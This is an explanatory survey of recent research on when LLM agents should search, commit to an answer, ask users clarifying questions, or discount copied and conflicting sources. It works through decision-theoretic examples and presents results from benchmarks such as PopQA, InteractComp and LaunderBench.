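Ding and colleagues give a simple rule: commit when the best box's probability exceeds the discount factor, and otherwise check the likeliest box. The first half always holds, because a plan that starts with a check can never earn more than γ. The second half is exact only when two boxes remain and one check is enough to find the prize. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a γ of 0.65, the simple rule favours checking, but committing is worth 0.6 and checking first only 0.559, because the agent may have to pay for a second check. The exact rule, which the paper's appendix derives, is to commit when

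$$q \geq \gamma\bigl(q + (1-q)V\bigr)$$

Here *q* is the probability of the most likely box, and *V* is the value of the game that remains if that box turns out to be empty.

Overconfidence makes an agent stop too early. Suppose the agent in the first example gives the most likely box a probability of 0.85 when the true figure is 0.6. It commits because its estimate exceeds 0.8. It expects to earn 0.85 but earns 0.6 on average, when checking would have earned 0.736. Underconfidence leads to unnecessary checks. An agent that gives a box a probability of 0.6 when the true figure is 0.9 checks first and earns at most 0.8, when committing immediately would have earned 0.9 on average.

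### Handing the agent a probability

Ding and colleagues gave 100 three-box problems to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. When given the probabilities, the model followed the best strategy in 94% of the problems if it could reason before acting and in 20% if it could not. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and each check cut the reward by four fifths. Without reasoning, the model checked the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the third. With reasoning, it calculated that guessing the 68% box immediately was worth 0.68, while checking it first was worth only 0.192.

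The model could therefore do the calculation once it had the numbers. In Calibrate-Then-Act (CTA), a separate procedure estimates the probabilities and writes them into the agent's prompt along with the costs, and the agent reasons from these numbers. Developers can also train an agent by reinforcement learning with these estimates in its prompt.

The researchers tried this on 1,000 questions from PopQA, a trivia set with many obscure facts. The agent could answer from memory or look up some text first, which multiplied its reward by a γ between 0.1 and 0.65. It should look something up when

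$$\gamma \times p_{\text{after lookup}} \geq p_{\text{from memory}}$$

One study estimated a model's chance of answering correctly from memory by asking for its confidence and correcting the stated value with isotonic regression. The correction reduced expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Since the model answers only 23% of the questions correctly from memory, most of the original error must have been overconfidence.

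An error of that size can easily reverse the decision. Suppose γ is 0.6 and the agent would be right 58% of the time after a lookup, so a lookup is worth about 0.35 on average. An agent with a 20% chance of being right from memory should look the answer up, but if it believes its chance is 80%, it answers at once and earns 0.20 on average.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
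| PopQA | Never look up | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| PopQA | Always look up | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| PopQA | Prompting, no reasoning | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| PopQA | Prompting, with reasoning | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| PopQA | CTA, prompting only | 51.2% | 0.293 |
| File reading | Prompting | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| File reading | CTA, prompting only | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| File reading | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| File reading | CTA with reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 0.268 |

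On PopQA, the agent that did not reason looked things up 98% of the time. It had the best accuracy, but the penalties for its lookups outweighed the gain. CTA scored only 0.010 higher than ordinary prompting with reasoning, and part of that gap could be chance. The two differed more clearly in behaviour. The CTA agent looked things up much more often when the penalty for a lookup was small, while the ordinarily prompted agent responded only weakly to the size of the penalty.

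In the file-reading task, the agent had to answer a question about a data file that could be in any of twelve formats, with hints in the file's name. It could run a test that revealed one detail of the format, or run its code to see if it worked, with a reward penalty for each. For CTA, a small network trained on file names estimated how likely each format was. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always tested before running any code, however small the penalty for a run. The CTA agent sometimes ran its code first, and earned significantly more reward when the penalty for a run was no larger than for a test. When the penalty for a run was two or four times as large, the two agents earned about the same. A fixed rule of trying the most likely format first did about as well as CTA except when the penalty for a run was largest, so much of the benefit came from knowing the most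 likely format.

An overconfident model's raw confidence could be worse for an agent than no estimate at all. When Ding and colleagues replaced the CTA agent's format estimates with uniform probabilities, which carry no information, its reward fell from 0.269 to 0.251. When they gave it wrong answers at 95% confidence, its reward fell to 0.203.

### Whether choices match stated probabilities

A good probability estimate is useless if the agent does not act on it. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their decisions in medical diagnosis. The cases concerned structural heart disease, diabetes, and children with fever or persistent crying. For each patient, the researchers asked GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation,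 for a decision of yes, no or defer.

The researchers looked for patterns that any consistent decision-maker should show, whatever its priorities, so they did not have to assume how bad each kind of mistake would be. For instance, a model's stated probability should reflect all the information about the diagnosis that its decision uses. If a model gives many patients the same 40% probability of illness but says yes more often for those who turn out to be ill, its decisions use information that the 40% leaves out.

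All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though many only mildly. To measure the size of each failure, the researchers trained a program to predict each decision from the stated probability, then added the true diagnosis as an input. This improved the predictions by less than 5% in nine combinations. The largest improvement was 23%, for DeepSeek R1 on the fever task.

A higher stated probability should also never make a model less inclined to choose yes over no, and 15 of the 16 combinations passed that test. Half of the combinations had at least one significant violation in choices that involved deferring, although GPT-5 with high reasoning had none. Deferring is the closest of these choices to waiting for more evidence, so the models were least consistent on the choice that a stopping rule would depend on.

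A model can pass such tests with a badly chosen threshold, since it would be consistent whether it said yes only above 99% confidence or above 10%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models adjust their threshold to the stakes. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. By the same arithmetic as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring scheme, answering scores better on average than declining only above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, and only above 99% when it is 100. The models, mostly from 2025, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

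Barkan and colleagues' models chose roughly rationally given their stated confidence, but the experiment penalized a failure exactly as much as it rewarded a success. Wang and colleagues found that decisions mostly fitted stated confidence for penalties up to 5, but not for larger ones. The models seem to be about equally willing to answer whatever the penalty, which suits low stakes.

Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this greatly improved scores at penalties of 10 and above. GPT-5-mini's average, divided by 1 + λ to make penalties comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten models still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high, so each would have done better by declining every question.

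### Searching too little and too much

The same model can gather too little evidence on one kind of question and too much on another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. They counted a tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The table gives both errors, skipping a needed tool and using an unneeded one, as shares of all questions.

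| Model | Arithmetic: needed but not used | Arithmetic: used but not needed | Factual: needed but not used | Factual: used but not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

Qwen3-8B called the calculator far too often, but it searched too little more often than it searched too much. A general instruction to use tools either more or less would therefore help with one problem and worsen the other. Cheng and colleagues could often detect from a model's activations whether it needed a tool. Most errors arose between that signal and the decision to call the tool.

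Their definition of "needed" leaves out any penalty for using the tool. A model that is right nine times in ten without the tool still counts as needing it. But if using the tool reduced the reward by a fifth, answering at once would earn 0.9 on average and using the tool at most 0.8.

Other researchers have found agents that stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write documentation, cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) found a similar tendency in GPT-5. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a research agent tended to settle on the first defensible explanation after one shallow pass. It searched more when an outside program blocked it from finishing, although one run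 still ended with its initial answer.

Searching too much can waste money and lead a model to answer questions it should decline. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on a set of questions, half of which had no answer (for example, who won the 2030 World Cup). Access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which the models correctly declined to answer the others from 54.7% to 47.7%. OpenAI's o4-mini reached its best accuracy at about seven searches, and allowing it up to 19 mostly added cost.

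An ideal agent can ignore evidence that doesn't help, so in the formula for the value of information, more evidence never lowers the expected result, leaving aside the resources spent gathering it. These models could not ignore unhelpful evidence. When they searched for answers to unanswerable questions, most of the text they found seemed to support some answer, and only 13% to 22% of the documents indicated that there was none. When a model found only documents indicating that there was no answer, it declined to answer at least about 90% of the time.

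Agents also waste effort on long searches. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on 830 hard research questions. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate, at 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33 searches and got 38.0% right. Successful runs usually found their evidence early and stopped soon afterward, while failed runs went on much longer and found little more. Stopping every run after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy, assuming the final answers stayed the same. A fixed limit would save a lot of effort but cut off some runs that would have succeeded later.

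A better rule for when to stop searching would depend on what the searches find. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this by giving them a search tool that sometimes failed and returned irrelevant text. Every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called a failing tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and generally kept searching on the rest until they ran out of steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114 of the 284.

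Adding information to the prompt did not reliably help. When the smaller models were told they had eight actions, they mostly waited until the eighth to answer, and when told they had sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth. Stating a price for each search did not make them respond to the evidence either. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B stopped early, but it did so even when the tool was about to recover. A program that forced the agent to answer after five useless results in a row worked better, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's average success from 50% to 60%. The limit of five suited tools that recovered within three failures, and tools that took longer to recover would need a higher limit.

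These results seem less encouraging than Ding and colleagues', whose agent followed a nearly perfect strategy once it had the right numbers. But that agent had exact probabilities and a simple penalty to work with in the box game, while Zhang and colleagues' agents had to estimate from a series of failed searches how likely the next one was to work.

Training may encourage agents both to search unnecessarily and to answer too early. *SAAS* (2026) found that rewarding an agent only for its final answer soon led it to search by default, because the reward did not reflect whether a search was needed. Such a reward also does not discourage the agent from answering too early when the answer happens to be right.

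### When one number is not enough

In the box game, each check discounts the reward, but a wrong guess just earns nothing. Real mistakes can be worse than doing nothing. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and a γ of 0.65, committing at once was worth 0.6, compared with 0.559 for checking until sure. If a wrong guess instead loses 1 point, committing at once is worth only 0.2, while checking until sure is still worth 0.559 because the agent never guesses wrong. The agent now has to consider both how much each check reduces the reward and how much a wrong guess loses.

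It needs more if errors differ in kind. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, deals with household and factory robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and the robot's operator sets a loss for every combination:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
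| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that an instruction is clear. If the other 10% is the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, the robot should carry it out, because the expected loss is 0.5 for acting and 0.9 for asking. If the other 10% is the chance that the instruction is unsafe, the robot should ask, because the expected loss is 2.0 for acting and 1.1 for asking. A single confidence threshold cannot produce both decisions, since the robot is equally confident in each case. When the instruction might be unsafe, the robot needs to be about 95% sure that it is clear before acting.

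In text-based tests with three small models, Derner's system carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods. But Derner used the same table of losses to guide the system and to score it, so the comparison matters only to someone who roughly accepts those losses. He describes them as a preference, not an estimate. Someone has to decide how many needless questions are worth asking to avoid an injury, although an agent can learn from evidence how likely the injury is.

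An agent's searches are easy to price. Xie and colleagues count each one as equal to 500 generated tokens, based on typical commercial rates. Their measure leaves out the harm from a wrong answer, which depends on who relies on it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to fixed confidence thresholds for a similar reason, because the stakes differ too much between tasks such as a guessing game and a medical diagnosis. Even a full table of losses puts an operator's wasted minute and a bystander's injury on one scale, although different people bear these losses and may not agree on how to weigh them against each other.

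An agent can sometimes decide with only a rough idea of the stakes. After a passed test, the coding agent's repair has odds of 4.5 to 1 of being right, so submitting it makes sense if a faulty repair does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The agent only needs to know whether the ratio of harm to good is above or below 4.5. For a change to a draft web page, it is probably below. For a change that could erase customer records, it is almost certainly above, so the agent should look for more evidence or leave the records alone.

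## Asking the user what a request means

More evidence helps only if it is about what the agent is unsure of. An agent unsure what the purchasing manager meant by "reliable" can read every delivery record and defect log in the company. These will show which supplier was most punctual and which had the fewest defects, but not which of these the manager cares about. The manager's request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details the agent needs to carry it out. The agent has to ask for them unless the manager has written them down somewhere.

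An agent can still rule out some readings of a request by searching. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, give the example of an assistant told to call "Alex from work". The user's contacts include two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the assistant does not need to ask which one the user means. If both had work numbers, the assistant could not tell from the contact list.

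*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2025) tests how well search agents answer ambiguous questions. Each of its 210 questions describes something obscure using only features that it shares with something better known. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a fast projectile that their opponents try to intercept. The description fits baseball, but the answer is Hornussen, a Swiss sport played with a puck and a long rod. The agent can search the web or question a simulated user, who knows the missing details and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The table shows the percentage of questions that two OpenAI models from 2025 answered correctly.

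| What the model could use | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| Search | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| Questions to the user | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| All the missing details, given at the start | 67.9% | 71.5% |

Search scored low partly because Deng and colleagues rewrote any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. More surprisingly, both models did worse when they could search and ask questions than when they could only ask, probably because they searched instead of asking. When the researchers required GPT-5 to ask more questions before answering, its accuracy on a sample of 50 rose from 20% to 40%.

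Asking more often was not always enough. GPT-4o-mini asked a question in 74% of its turns and got only 7% of the answers right. In one failed run on the Hornussen question, an agent asked four questions, all about features of ice hockey, and then answered "ice hockey". An agent needs both to ask readily and to choose good questions, and newer models may be better at both.

### Reporting two kinds of doubt

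An agent's confidence score can be low because the task is hard, even when the request is clear, so a low score alone is not a reason to ask the user what the request means. The score can also be high when the agent should ask, if the agent has silently picked one reading and is confident it can carry it out.

To separate these cases, Matsnev has the agent report two numbers at every step. Action confidence is the agent's estimate that its next action will bring it closer to finishing the task as it understands it. Request uncertainty measures how much the request leaves open. It is 0 if the request has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing and many readings are equally valid. Each step runs as follows:

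1. The model reads the request, the latest observation and the history, and reasons about them in writing.
2. It states its request uncertainty and explains it.
3. It proposes an action and states its action confidence, again with an explanation.
4. If the request uncertainty is at or above a threshold, normally 0.5, the agent asks for clarification instead of taking the proposed action.
5. The program adds all of this to the history, where later steps can use it.

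Suppose a shopper writes "find me a shirt". The request doesn't give a size or colour, so the model rates its request uncertainty at 1. It proposes searching the shop for "shirt", with an action confidence of 0.9, because that is a sensible start whichever shirt the shopper wants. An agent that used only action confidence would run the search and might buy any shirt. Here the request uncertainty is above 0.5, so the agent asks for details, and the shopper replies that it should be a blue cotton shirt in medium for under $40. Request uncertainty falls to 0 and the search goes ahead. If the agent later finds six nearly identical blue shirts, its action confidence might drop to 0.4 while its request uncertainty stays at 0. It should then read the product pages more closely instead of asking the shopper again.

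### How well the split works

Matsnev tested the method with five models on online shopping and on household tasks in a text simulation. Each model attempted 100 tasks of each kind with each method. Matsnev removed details from half of the requests. The altered shopping requests kept only the type of product and the price limit. The altered household requests lost either the object or the destination, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". An agent that asked about one of these requests received the original version and continued the task.

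The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's clarification requests that concerned underspecified tasks. Recall is the share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asked for clarification.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. On household tasks, the two-number method's F1 averaged 0.68 across the five models, compared with 0.39 for agents that reported a single confidence score and 0.50 for agents that also kept their past scores in the history. On shopping tasks, the averages were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21, respectively. The table shows the two-number method's results for each model.

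| Model | Household: precision | Household: recall | Household: F1 | Shopping: precision | Shopping: recall | Shopping: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.938 | 0.484 | 0.638 | 0.267 | 0.105 | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.591 | 0.929 | 0.722 | 0.547 | 0.700 | 0.614 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.737 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.829 | 0.756 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.505 |
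| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.714 | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.250 |

These gains look smaller beside an agent that asks about every request. If half the requests are underspecified, that agent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The two-number method scores barely higher than this on household tasks and much lower on shopping tasks. However, F1 favors constant asking because it doesn't count the times an agent correctly proceeds without asking. If we count both kinds of correct decision, the method was right on about 68% of household requests, compared with 50% for always asking. On shopping requests it was right about 49% of the time, which is no better than chance.

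Some of the shopping results are worse than chance. Judging from its figures, GPT-OSS-120B asked about roughly 84% of the complete requests but only 26% of the incomplete ones. Perhaps detailed requests are harder to match to the products on sale, and the model mistook that difficulty for vagueness. GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and it completed 13.6% of the tasks, compared with 24.5% when it reported a single score. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, asked too often on household tasks, and its success rate fell from 54.0% to 22.9%.

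No single threshold suits every model. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's recall from 0.48 to 0.04. On average, 0.25 and 0.5 worked about equally well, and 0.75 was clearly worse.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from having two scores. The single-score agents were told to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. The new prompt went much further, telling the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option and requiring it to ask above the threshold. A single-score agent with equally forceful instructions might have closed some of the gap.

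Reporting the extra number did not make action confidence noticeably worse at predicting failure. Matsnev also found that multiplying the confidences from all the steps of a household task gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 for predicting failure with GPT-5.1, but replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.92 to 0.94. Failed attempts had more steps, so the product mostly measured their length.

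The extra reporting may make agents slightly worse at the tasks. Across all models and five sets of tasks, average success was 28.6% with a single score, 27.8% with remembered scores and 27.0% with two numbers. In some failed runs, the agent wrote at length about whether the request was clear but reasoned little about its action. One remedy is to have one agent judge whether the request is clear and another do the task. *Ask or Assume* did this for underspecified software repairs, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and solved 69.4% of them, significantly more than a single agent did.

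### Choosing what to ask

Matsnev's method decides when to ask but does not compare possible questions. Suri and colleagues' system, SAGE-Agent, does so by looking at the settings that a tool needs before it can run. It lists the possible tool calls, estimates the probability that each is the one the user wants, and scores every candidate question *q*:

$$\text{score}(q) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max p \text{ after the reply}\bigr] - \max p \text{ now} - \lambda n_q$$

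Here *p* is the probability of a tool call, and *n_q* is the number of times the agent has already asked about the same settings. The agent asks the question with the highest score, and stops asking when that score is below a tenth of the probability of its best tool call.

Suppose the shop sells shirts in four colours and three sizes. SAGE-Agent treats the options for an unknown setting as equally likely, so its best guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. Learning the colour would leave three possible shirts and raise the chance to 1/3, a gain of 0.25. Learning the size would leave four and raise it to 1/4, a gain of about 0.17. The agent therefore ranks the question about colour higher. That ranking may be wrong, because the score measures only the probability of an exact match, not how much each detail matters. Many shoppers would accept another colour but not a shirt that is too small.

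With GPT-4o, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls right on ambiguous requests and asked 1.39 questions on average. The best competing method got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. But SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 questions even when the request was already complete. The formula penalizes only repeated questions, so it doesn't account for the user's time when the agent first asks about a detail.

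SAGE-Agent works without training, but Suri and colleagues used its probabilities to train two small models in a separate experiment. The models had to choose whether to ask a question, call a tool, answer directly or decline. The reward for a tool call grew with the probability that the call was right, and the reward for a question grew as that probability fell. Training with these rewards raised the smaller model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%, while the same training without the probability weighting raised it to 55.0%.

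Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models relying on prompting alone either asked for clarification on every query or asked vague questions. Their training method rewards each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model assigns to the known right answer.

### Questions that users cannot answer

A question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. A user can usually paste in an error message, but is unlikely to know the order in which a program runs its internal components. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters* by removing information from bug reports. A coding agent fixed 41.6% of the bugs with the full reports and 22.4% with the shortened ones. It could then send questions to a simulated user who had the full report.

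| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Small model trained to ask | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Same model, trained without a reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |

The trained model did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions, mainly by asking more often about the error itself. Without the reward for answerable questions, asking was hardly better than staying silent. Even the fully trained model asked only 37% of the time for something that was in the full report but missing from the short one. Real users may know more than a report contains, or less, so this figure is a rough guide to what they could answer.

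### How often real requests need a question

Questions also take up the user's time, and benchmarks can understate this burden. Suppose an agent has a precision and recall of 0.7, close to the averages on Matsnev's household tasks, when half the requests are incomplete. It then asks about 70% of incomplete requests and 30% of complete ones. If only one request in ten is incomplete, it asks about 7 incomplete requests and 27 complete ones in every hundred. Its precision drops to about 0.21, meaning that roughly four of every five questions are needless.

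The benchmarks also treat every missing detail as one that matters. Someone who says "put a mug somewhere" may not care where it goes, in which case asking has no value.

Records of real use give some idea of what people leave out of their requests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches at length and writes a report with citations. The users reworded a query after seeing the answer in 203 cases, and 176 of the rewrites added information. The original had most often lacked a limit such as a period or place (45%), a precise technical term (37%) or a preference about the answer (33%). The sample includes only rewritten queries, so it can't show how common incomplete requests are.

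Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents. The reports met the users' needs less well, especially when a limit or a technical term was missing, while missing preferences mattered less. The citations were about as accurate as before, so checking them would not reveal that a report answered the wrong question. Most often the agents did not notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead without asking.

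Coding agents do ask users questions in everyday use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than users interrupted it. This comparison does not show how many of the questions were needed.

### When nobody can answer

An agent working overnight may have nobody to ask, and a user may reply "I don't know". The agent then has to choose a reading of the request and should tell the user which one it chose, though telling them does not make the choice right. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing missing. The comparison is somewhat biased against stated assumptions, because agents probably notice a gap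 more often when it is serious. It still suggests that an agent should ask when someone can answer, rather than just state an assumption.

An agent states its interpretation of a request mainly so that the user can correct it. A manager who reads at the top of a report that the agent took "reliable" to mean "on time" can object at once, rather than several pages later. If there are only a few plausible interpretations and each takes little work to check, the agent can cover them all, for example by naming the most punctual supplier and the one with the fewest defects. It should also put off any step that depends on the interpretation and is hard to undo. The agent can compare suppliers overnight, but it should wait to sign a year's contract until the manager has confirmed what "reliable" meant.

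## Weighing sources that contradict each other

Suppose the purchasing manager confirms that "reliable" meant "on time". The agent searches again and finds an internal report that ranks Supplier B first for March and a trade article that ranks Supplier C first. Before choosing between the two sources, the agent has to work out whether they really contradict each other.

### Apparent and real conflicts

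Many contradictions disappear once the agent checks what each source describes. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gives the example of two passages about "Jordan", one about the basketball player and one about a university teacher. Both can be true, and a good answer covers both people, not just the famous one. The paper also distinguishes outdated information from false information by whether it was ever true.

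| Cause of the conflict | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different meanings | One source counts an order as late if any part of it is late, the other only if all of it is | Use the definition the manager has in mind, or give both figures |
| Different dates | A safety certificate was valid in January and expired in March | Use the status on the date in question |
| Error in one source | A clerk typed the wrong arrival date | Find the original record and set the wrong figure aside |
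| Real disagreement | Two inspectors check the same parts against the same standard and reach opposite verdicts | Report both verdicts and look for evidence that could decide between them |

Plain errors may be the rarest reason that sources conflict in ordinary web searches. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Arie Cattan and colleagues had experts label the top Google results for 458 queries. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reports that the results for 161 of these queries did not conflict. For 115 queries the results gave different answers that could all be correct, for another 115 they reflected different opinions, and for 62 some were out of date. Only five queries involved a source that was simply wrong. An agent that treats every discrepancy as a mistake would therefore misread most of them, though errors may be more common on obscure topics or in a company's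 own files.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) found that most of the conflicts it studied between reports came from differences in date, definition or method of measurement, rather than direct disagreement. The 32 models it tested recalled the conflicting claims completely in 39% of cases when the sources measured something differently, but in only 18% when the sources described different times or directly disagreed.

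*BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark of conflicting medical findings, counts two claims as a direct contradiction only if they remain incompatible under the same conditions. For example, two trials of a drug might get different results because one tested older patients. An agent can apply the same rule, but it should ask whether the difference could plausibly have changed the result. Any two studies differ in some way, so a careless agent could explain away every contradiction.

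### What copied reports are worth

When a conflict remains, the agent has to weigh the evidence on each side. Bayes' rule lets it multiply the likelihood ratios of several reports, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose three articles name Supplier C as the most punctual, and each favours that claim 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, three independent articles give

$$1 \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$$

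or 64 to 1 in favour. If two of the articles copied the third without checking it, they add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1.

Whether the articles are independent can determine which conclusion is more likely once contrary evidence turns up. Suppose the agent finds a delivery record that favours the opposite conclusion 10 to 1. If the articles are independent, the odds for the claim fall to 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. If they all go back to one report, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%.

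Reports can also share a source without being exact copies, as when three journalists attend the same briefing and each make some mistakes of their own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of such reports in a simple model where each report is right 65% of the time. They measured dependence as the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is. The last column below applies their results to three agreeing reports, starting from even odds.

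| Dependence between reports | Three reports are worth | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

A correlation of only 0.3 removes almost two thirds of what the second and third reports would otherwise add.

Telling the model to count each source once is an obvious remedy, but it can make the model's probabilities less accurate. Shao and colleagues gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources, with and without this instruction. When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their probabilities became less accurate because they discarded useful evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they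 were copies. An agent therefore needs some idea of how closely the reports depend on each other.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) describes several signs that one source copied another. Links and quotations can show copying directly, publication dates indicate who copied whom, and similar wording can reveal copying when no link remains. Any of these signs can be missing or misleading. Shared mistakes are another sign, because careful independent writers often agree when they are all right but seldom make the same mistake. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) cites earlier work that used shared mistakes to detect copying between websites.

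Asking several agents to check a claim raises the same problem. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model, document collection or search tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. In simulations for *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), all the reports came from one piece of evidence, and treating them as independent produced greater overconfidence with each added report.

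### How models respond to repetition

Language models often give too much weight to repeated copies of the same information. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) found that supplying four copies of one record shifted models' decisions by 9 to 52 percentage points. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models on false claims about invented people and let the models answer "unsure". Microsoft's phi4 accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59% under the same conditions, and to 100% when the three reports were worded differently. An agent could therefore be especially easy to mislead with paraphrases of a single report, even though they add no independent evidence.

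Jiao and colleagues tested whether models notice when several pages depend on one weak source. In one of their 100 invented cases, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of the town of Veramoor, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits guessing. Seven of twelve models presented these weakly sourced claims as established fact in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five, GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models, did so in at most 5%. Those five also accepted 79% to 100% of similar claims that were backed by independent records, so they were not refusing to commit to any claim at all.

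But some of the good results depended on the forum writer's admission. The researchers ran a second test in which every page had the same neutral tone and only the citations differed. The table shows how many of 100 claims each model presented as established.

| Model | All pages share one origin | Pages have two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
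| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the top three models changed their answers much in response to the citations. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had apparently relied on the wording of the original page in the first test.

A model can also recognize that sources share an origin but fail to account for it in its answer. When asked directly, GPT-4o identified the evidence as weak or circular in 97 of the 100 original cases. But when it wrote a summary and answered from that summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 cases. Attaching GPT-4o's own assessment of the sources to the summary reduced that number to three.

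An agent that condenses its notes during a long task should therefore record its judgment of the sources alongside their claims. But that judgment has to be right, because when the researchers used a weaker model to judge the sources, the models answering from its notes repeated its mistakes in 159 of 164 cases. The test also supplied every citation, while an agent on the open web would often have to guess which source copied which.

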